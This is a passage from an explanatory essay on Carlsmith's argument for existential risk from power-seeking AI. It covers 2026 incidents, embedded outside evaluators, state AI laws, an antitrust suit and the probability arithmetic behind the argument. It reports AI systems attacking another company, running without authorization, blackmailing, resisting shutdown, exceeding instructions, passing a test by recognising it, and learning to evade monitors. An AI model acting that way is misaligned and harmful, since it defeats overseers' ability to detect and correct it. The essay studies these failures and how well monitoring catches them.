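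In terms of Carlsmith's model, the companies said that M was not very bad, because a failure would be tolerable, rather than that q was low. Outsiders with access to nonpublic evidence have sometimes agreed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, though METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

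These releases refute the simplest version of the aircraft objection, that nobody would deploy a system with a known alignment problem. They are weaker evidence for premise 4, because a company that tolerates small failures might still hold back a system that could do a trillion dollars of damage. No incident reported so far has caused close to that much damage.

In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the details shook the AI field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The attack didn't depend on a public release. Apollo Research, a safety organization, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It also warns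 that a misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company that built it, for instance by running without authorization or corrupting its successor.

Carlsmith's framework covers unintentional deployment and internal use only awkwardly. When a system breaks out by itself, nobody has weighed the costs and benefits of deploying it. If a company uses an unreleased model for its own research, the model may already have enough real-world influence to count as deployed, but the decision to use it gets much less attention than a product launch. Refusing to buy a dangerous product also gives people no say in how its developer uses it internally.

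### What outside assessors may see and publish

Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the events of 2026 partly by inviting outside evaluators to work inside the companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving them "ongoing, employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. The evaluators could make developers' beliefs about their systems more accurate and give the public a way to check those beliefs.

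Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun this work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees use the company's equipment and offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's conclusions but can require it to remove some sensitive information. METR had worked under stricter terms when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's account of misalignment for it in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They had only the company's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it didn't remove anything.

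In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their assignments are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its staff will examine whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

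| Assessor | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, with employee-like access | Its conclusions, without a veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
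| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their raw written reasoning, and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | Results on released models only, with redactions; a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full findings |

The restriction on Transluce matters because models in internal use can be dangerous before the public has access to them. Transluce will study at least one such model but can't publish the results. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

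NPR quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of them seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program and its choice of assessors but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise.

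METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows both the value and the limits of such access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and accepted no payment. They found that the public had received a simplified picture. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that, in Anthropic's public report, AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of its research. The private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and noted that the true figure could plausibly be higher.

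Outsiders would not have learned this without METR, but Anthropic's redactions prevent them from checking most of METR's reasoning. The agreement let METR disclose the redactions, which Anthropic said were meant to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it found the redactions justified on balance. Even if the newer ones are equally justified, they leave the public relying more on METR's judgment.

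That makes METR's independence important. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that any authority it has depends on Anthropic's consent. METR itself discloses the social ties. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have state power behind them.

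Assessors can therefore help most when a company has misjudged its system and would act differently if it knew better. They can also make recklessness more embarrassing. But they can't stop a company that understands the risk and accepts it. These agreements also cover only two developers.

### State laws and the antitrust dispute

Three American states have passed laws with mandatory requirements for AI developers. As The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarizes them, California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

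An Illinois law that also takes effect at the start of 2027 goes further. It is the first to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and the audits begin in 2028.

A $1 million fine would hardly affect the decision of the company in the example that expects to gain $10 billion. These laws are more likely to work by spreading information. If one developer has to report an incident within three days, others can check their own systems for the same fault, and regulators, customers and courts can react. The revenue requirement limits New York's law to the biggest companies. That is sensible if only they can build the most dangerous systems, but the fifty-developer example shows how much risk could remain if smaller companies catch up.

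Reporting requirements don't remove the pressure to keep up with competitors. Developers could reduce it by agreeing to slow down, since a company that waits loses less if its rivals wait too. But antitrust law exists partly to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't have to wait for one.

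The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their concern is reasonable, because companies could use a safety agreement to keep prices high or shut out new rivals. But uncertainty about the law also gives a company an excuse not to coordinate. Guidance could let companies share test results and incident reports but not agree on release dates, though an agreement on timing would relieve the pressure most directly. Amodei sees embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any commitments to slow down, so the limits on what they can see matter here too.

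### Whether early failures lead to correction

Carlsmith doubted premise 4 mainly because he expected a good number of "warning shots" before any disaster on this scale. These are cases in which fairly weak systems seek power in misaligned ways and people notice and correct them. He quotes Ben Garfinkel, who has argued that if AI improves gradually and the problem is real, people should see signs of it well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably won't go on building systems that keep failing in alarming ways.

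History gives this some support. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, perhaps more than they should have, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans. Climate change is a less encouraging example. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions continued because many actors had reasons not to stop.

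Carlsmith sees several ways warnings could fail. People might recognize the problem without knowing how to solve it. They might solve it, but less careful developers might press ahead anyway, perhaps because the safer method costs more or makes the system less capable. A correction might also remove only the failures that people can see. More capable systems should be better at predicting which attempts to gain power will fail, so warnings could become rarer even if the systems were no safer.

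Suppose a company's monitors catch half of all incidents and record 100 in a year, so the true number is 200. The company then retrains the system, and the monitors record only 20 the next year. If they still catch half, the true number has fallen to 40, and the retraining has largely worked. But if the system has learned to avoid the monitors and they now catch only a tenth, the true number is still 200. The recorded count is the same in both cases, so someone has to measure what share of incidents the monitors miss. One way to do this is to attack the monitors deliberately. A member of METR's staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

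Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026), a French news report from October, counted an incident of agents exceeding their instructions every one or two weeks since late August. The companies responded to these warnings. Anthropic cut off web access in its internal tests, reexamined its earlier claims about Claude's motives, and gave METR access. OpenAI brought in four assessors. Their response was faster than the response to climate change, and it counts against the idea that developers will ignore failures.

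But most of these measures restrict or observe the systems rather than change what they are trying to do. Anthropic did retrain its models against blackmail, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score depended partly on recognizing the test, which makes it close to the kind of superficial correction Carlsmith feared. OpenAI's promise of employee-like access became noticeably weaker within about two months. Both cases are reasons to doubt the corrections, though in the blackmail case Anthropic's own researchers discovered the problem.

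The time between a warning and the next generation of systems matters as much as anyone's willingness to act. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. If the estimate is right and a faulty correction takes a year to discover, twice as much progress will have happened in that year as would have at the earlier rate, and the systems that have inherited the fault may be much better at hiding it.

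## Assigning probabilities and finding which premises carry the argument

The table multiplies the conditional probabilities that Carlsmith gave the six premises in 2021. The last column shows what the product would be if the premise in that row were certain and his other five figures stayed the same.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far | Final result if this premise were certain |
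|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become feasible | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. Practical PS-alignment is much harder | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| 4. High-impact failures happen | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| 5. Nearly everyone is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

Premises 3 and 5 have the lowest probabilities, so they limit the overall probability the most. Proving either one would raise it to almost 13%, while proving premise 6 would hardly change it. But halving the probability of any of the six premises would halve the overall probability.

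Carlsmith asked readers to put very little weight on these numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about. He also had doubts that weren't about any one premise. He suspected that detailed visions of the future like this one generally turn out wrong, often in ways nobody discussed, and most of the people he talked to about AI risk were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

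In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, but his note about the change includes no new figures for the individual premises. Greater confidence in premises 1 and 2 can't fully explain the increase, because setting both to 100% and keeping his other four figures gives only 9.9%. For readers in 2026, the success of AI agents makes premises 1 and 2 much more likely than they seemed in 2021, which can nearly double the original estimate. Going far beyond 10% requires a higher probability for premise 3, 4 or 5.

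When he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, Carlsmith wrote that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. This figure has no 2070 deadline and isn't tied to the six premises, so we can't compare it directly with the earlier ones. But he said that thinking through the most promising plan for safe superintelligence had made him more pessimistic. As he sees it, the plan is either to get lucky or to have less capable AIs solve the problem quickly, although people would struggle to check their work.

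### From a trillion dollars of damage to disempowerment

A trillion dollars of damage falls far short of permanently disempowering humanity. Carlsmith gave premise 5 only 40% because he could imagine AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure on a growing scale while people still managed to contain them. Governments might respond with recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans. But he thought the situation would be dire by then, because an adequate response would probably have to address whatever had caused the earlier failures. Some misaligned systems might also behave well for years after release and seek power only once other systems had thrown society into disorder.

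In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares argues that premise 5 is much more likely than this. He thinks few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so a terrible but survivable failure probably won't happen. If one did, he expects people would fail to act on the warning. He regards Covid-19 as a $10 trillion warning, and doubts that it will lead to a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous.

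Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling. He told Soares he had been considering changing his figure for premise 5, because full disempowerment might accompany trillion-dollar failures more often than he had assumed. To bring the total to 10% without other changes, he would have to raise premise 5 to about 78%. But he thought people would react very strongly if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, and he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's large computing clusters. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but expects AI to pass through that range of abilities too quickly for it to happen.

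Someone could deny premise 6 by arguing that all sufficiently intelligent minds come to want the right things, so even misaligned AI systems would create a good future without us. Carlsmith doubts this, since an AI programmed to lose at chess won't come to see that it ought to win if you make it more intelligent. He accepts that it may eventually be right for humanity to share power with AI systems, especially conscious and cooperative ones, but he wants humanity to choose this deliberately.

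### Moving doubt from premise 3 to premise 4

Given the first two premises, Carlsmith's figures imply a 40% × 65% = 26% chance that premises 3 and 4 are both true. Suppose we weakened premise 3 to claim only that *fully* PS-aligned systems will be much harder to build than useful systems that aren't fully PS-aligned. This is much easier to accept, since one physically possible bad input is enough to keep a system from being fully PS-aligned. If we gave the weaker premise 90%, the probability of premise 4 would have to fall from 65% to about 29% (26% ÷ 90%) to keep the joint probability the same.

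The final result is still about 5%, and we have learned nothing new about AI. Premise 4 has dropped from 65% to 29% because it now has to cover something that used to be part of premise 3, namely whether the inputs that make these systems seek power will come up in use. We can separate this out:

0.90 × 0.44 × 0.65 ≈ 0.26.

Here 0.90 is the probability that full PS-alignment is much harder, and 0.65 is Carlsmith's original figure for premise 4. The 0.44 is the probability that practical PS-alignment is also much harder, given that full PS-alignment is. Carlsmith admits he has no direct argument for this step. Weakening premise 3 makes it look more probable, but anyone making the argument still has to defend the 0.44.

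The choice of definition therefore determines which evidence supports which premise. Laboratory cases of blackmail or resistance to shutdown support the 90% estimate much more strongly than the 29% estimate.

In practice, the weaker premise 3 might raise the joint probability slightly. It includes many futures that the original premises leave out, in which practical alignment is fairly easy but somebody careless causes a trillion-dollar failure anyway. Suppose practical alignment is fairly easy in all of the extra 50 percentage points for premise 3, and the chance of such a failure there is 5%. The joint probability then rises by 2.5 points to 28.5%, and premise 4 should get about 32%.

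### Where the reviewers put their doubt

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report and published twelve of the reviews, most with a probability for each premise. Some reviewers reached similar conclusions about premises 3 and 4 together while disagreeing sharply about each of them:

| Reviewer | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Both | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | 7.5% | 0.4% |
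| Anonymous software engineer | 80% | 10% | 8% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 50% | 40% | 20% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 65% | 26% | 5% |
| David Wallace | 30% | 95% | 28.5% | 2% |
| Eli Lifland | 75% | 90% | 67.5% | 30% |

Garfinkel mainly contests premise 3, because he thinks it may be easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power. The software engineer, who worked on an AI research team, thinks alignment will probably be hard but expects people to notice early failures and correct them before they become very damaging. Their joint probabilities are almost the same, but different evidence would change their minds. A series of failed attempts to train out power-seeking should worry Garfinkel a lot. The engineer already expects such failures, and should worry more if companies kept deploying the systems anyway.

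Wallace, a philosopher, suspects that nobody will learn how to build APS systems without also learning a good deal about their goals and motivations. If that is wrong, he considers high-impact failures almost certain. His overall estimate is low mainly because he gives premise 1 a probability of only 10%.

Thorstad doubts premise 3 most, giving it 0.1% in his review. He gave premise 5 a probability of 0.5%, and his overall estimate was 0.00002%. At the other extreme, Daniel Kokotajlo gave every premise at least 75% and put the overall risk at 65%. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave premises 2, 3 and 4 the same probabilities as Carlsmith, but his overall estimate was 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's. He expected APS systems to take longer, thought people could correct failures fairly easily, and suspected that AI systems that did take over might have values only subtly different from ours, or even better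 ones.

### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 for a review by "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Twenty-one of them, ten classed as AI experts and eleven as non-experts, gave their estimates separately in September 2022. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform, and everyone could revise their answers until May 2023.

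| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | about 5% |
| Superforecasters' medians, September 2022 | 67.5% | 85% | 50% | 30% | 13.5% | 76.5% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Superforecasters' medians, May 2023 | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought the first three premises were more likely than Carlsmith did. Their final medians multiply to 42%, compared with his 21%. Once premise 4 is included, their medians imply about a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage by the route he describes, close to the 13.5% his figures imply. Almost all of the disagreement is about whether such failures would grow into the disempowerment of humanity, which Carlsmith gave a 40% chance and the superforecasters gave 5%.

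The forecasters' 40% for premise 6 lowers the result further, though forecasting skill may not help much with that premise. Carlsmith considers it largely a matter of ethics and sees little reason to defer to them on it. If his 95% replaced their 40%, the product of their medians would be 0.5%. He has moved only somewhat toward their overall estimate, partly because the arguments in their written reviews didn't persuade him.

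The median for each premise can come from a different person, so the six medians don't represent one person's reasoning, and their product need not match anyone's opinion. In September, individual estimates for premise 4 ranged from 0.001% to 100%. Between September and May, the product of the medians fell by about three quarters, while the median overall estimate more than tripled. The group also grew in that time, but the 1% clearly didn't come from multiplying the six medians.

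A later project covers similar steps without using Carlsmith's premises. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and discussion. The worried group's final median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. Both groups put the chance of very powerful AI by then at around 90%, so they largely agreed on a premise like Carlsmith's first. They disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, which corresponds roughly to premise 3. They also disagreed about how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond, which bear on premises 4 and 5.

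The groups also disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with the median skeptic expecting this in 2450 and the median worried participant in 2045. Their estimates were much closer for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, at 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the worried participants. Someone who expects slow change can therefore give a low probability by 2070 without being very confident that AI will remain safe. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps but would change their minds if AI systems demonstrated dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown.

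The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributed experts' disagreement about losing control of AI to different expectations about capabilities, behavior and deployment. These correspond fairly well to premises 1, 3 and 4.

### Does a chain of premises make the answer too low?

People who want to sound reasonable tend to avoid very high probabilities. If they are unsure about each of n premises and give each one 50%, the product is 1/2^n, whatever the premises are about. That is 12.5% for three premises and about 1.6% for six. Soares points out that Carlsmith's 5% lies between these two figures, close to their geometric mean. He worries that it reflects the number of steps more than the evidence, which he calls the "multi-stage fallacy".

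Soares thinks the conditional probabilities should get more extreme toward the end of a chain. If the first few steps of a prediction come true, the person who made it was probably right about something, which should make us more confident about the rest. His quick estimates for a three-premise version of the argument were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His estimates for the six-premise version were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the difference as a sign that the longer chain had lowered his answer, and suspected that even 77% was too low.

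The three-premise version comes from the appendix to Carlsmith's report, where Carlsmith included it partly to check for this kind of bias:

1. APS systems will become feasible: 65%.
2. Practically PS-aligned systems will be much harder to build than practically PS-misaligned ones that are superficially attractive to deploy: 35%.
3. Deployed, practically PS-misaligned systems will disempower humans on a scale that constitutes an existential catastrophe: 20%.

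Multiplying the probabilities in the shorter version gives 4.6%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He assigns the difficulty of alignment 35% in this version and 40% in the longer one, because the shorter version doesn't assume strong incentives, and without them fewer misaligned systems would look attractive to deploy. Comparing the two versions is a weak test of his estimates, since he deliberately kept them consistent and admits he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The shorter version's total should be slightly higher, because it covers every catastrophe that the longer one does and some that happen without strong incentives, but he regards differences this small as noise.

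Carlsmith agreed with Soares that a common cause, such as a very fast rise in AI capabilities or generally incompetent governments, could link the later premises. But he thinks the difficulty of alignment has little to do with when AI arrives or how well society responds. He also replied that some predictions require many separate things to happen. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, he thinks it is right to multiply the probabilities. He thinks the case for AI catastrophe has at least three distinct parts: AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it.

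The six-premise format doesn't force reviewers to a low estimate, since Lifland used it and reached 30%. Kokotajlo's answers fit Soares's worry better, because his six figures multiply to 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%. That gap doesn't show which number is more accurate, since someone guessing directly may overlook steps they should have considered separately.

Soares's second objection is about which outcome requires every condition to hold. In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, and we survive if any one of them doesn't. Carlsmith also restated the argument in terms of survival, but this only turns a 5% chance of catastrophe into a 95% chance of survival. Soares offers an argument in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and researchers take alignment seriously and work on it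 competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions 50%, 75% and 60%, and would then conclude that we have only a 22.5% chance of survival.

Carlsmith found this helpful but said the conclusion depends on whether we need all three. For example, researchers who weren't especially competent might still solve an easy problem. If we were certain to survive with all three conditions and had a 50% chance if any were missing, our chance of survival would be 22.5% + 77.5% × 50%, or about 61%. The 50% is invented, but the example shows how much the estimate depends on the claim that every condition is necessary.

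Lifland makes a similar objection, comparing AI policy to a strategy board game in which good players aim for positions from which they are likely to win. In AI, a winning position is one where nobody is likely to deploy a system that disempowers humanity. He thinks Carlsmith's premises lead readers to consider whether one system, or one set of systems, will cause a disaster, when safety requires every developer to avoid causing one. If many developers can build these systems, a very high probability of failure may be justified even though it feels overconfident.

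Carlsmith accepted that reaching such a state is important, but thought that estimating the chance of a near-ideal future would be too broad, because it would include the misuse of aligned AI and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that we could still consider which situations would be stable enough to avoid catastrophe. This seems right, and it is compatible with using the six premises, as long as the estimate for premise 4 covers all developers and the whole period to 2070.

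Participants in a discussion reported in *A model based approach to AI existential risk* similarly thought Carlsmith's model was biased toward optimism, but they recommended balancing it with a model in which survival requires many things to go right, rather than replacing it. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) examines a different model, in which several layers of protection protect humanity from disaster. He argues that for someone with no idea whether each layer will hold, dependence between the layers makes disaster more likely than it first appears.

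In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates calculates a risk of about 1.6% and argues that averages mislead when the conditional probabilities could be wrong by orders of magnitude. He thinks the risk is more likely than not below 3%. He could be right even if we should act on a higher figure. For example, if we assigned a 90% chance to the risk being 1% and a 10% chance to it being 40%, the risk would probably be 1%, but our overall probability of catastrophe would be 4.9%.

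The choice of method can affect an estimate more than new evidence does. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* gives one person's estimate, based on an argument with 11 claims. It attributes most of the increase since the previous estimate to a change in the forecasting model. The old model had reduced the result by more than a factor of ten.

Carlsmith's total also leaves out some catastrophes, such as one caused by power-seeking systems that don't qualify as APS systems, so he calls the total a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. Soares thinks the omitted cases add more, while Carlsmith doubts that they account for close to half of the risk. The total is a lower bound only if the six figures are right. If the probability of premise 3 is 10% instead of 40%, the total falls to 1.3%, and the omitted cases may not make up the difference.

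### Three mistakes and what they do to the result

Suppose a reader starts with Carlsmith's figures but thinks he overlooked a 50% chance that developers will learn to train power-seeking out of their systems. The reader should cut the probability of premise 3 from 40% to 20%, which lowers the result from 5.1% to 2.6%. Halving the probability of premise 4 for the same reason would lower the result to 1.3%, but it would count the same doubt twice, because that probability is already estimated on the assumption that no such easy solution exists.

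A reader can also forget to update on the earlier premises. Say we think society is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI:

| | Chance of a trillion-dollar failure | Chance that it then leads to disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Competent society | 40% | 10% |
| Incompetent society | 90% | 60% |

The average chance of a trillion-dollar failure is 65%, the same as Carlsmith's figure for premise 4. Premise 5 should get about 45%, because a trillion-dollar failure would be evidence that we live in the incompetent society, raising the probability of that from 50% to about 69%. Simply averaging the last column leaves that probability at 50% and gives 35%.

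The error is far larger if someone ignores the conditions altogether. Carlsmith's figures imply a 13.5% probability that the first four premises are all true, and 5.4% for the first five. A reader who took such running totals as the probabilities of the individual premises and multiplied them would get about 0.003% instead of 5%. In the superforecasters' review, one forecaster gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises and 5% overall, but this person's six figures multiply to only 0.007%. The last three make much more sense as running totals, so this forecaster may have ignored the conditions. Thorstad lists the premises without their conditions, so multiplying probabilities for his versions would also be a mistake.

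The remaining mistake is to change the meaning of "misaligned" between premises, which raises the final probability. A reader might assign 90% to premise 3 because full PS-alignment seems so difficult, but keep Carlsmith's 65% for premise 4, which assumes that practical PS-alignment is much harder. The two premises then have a joint probability of 58.5% instead of 26%, and the final result is 11.6%, because the reader has left out the factor of 0.44 that would reduce 90% to 40%.

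These mistakes can also cancel out. If the same reader halved premise 4 because of a doubt already counted elsewhere, the result would be 5.8%, close to Carlsmith's own estimate.
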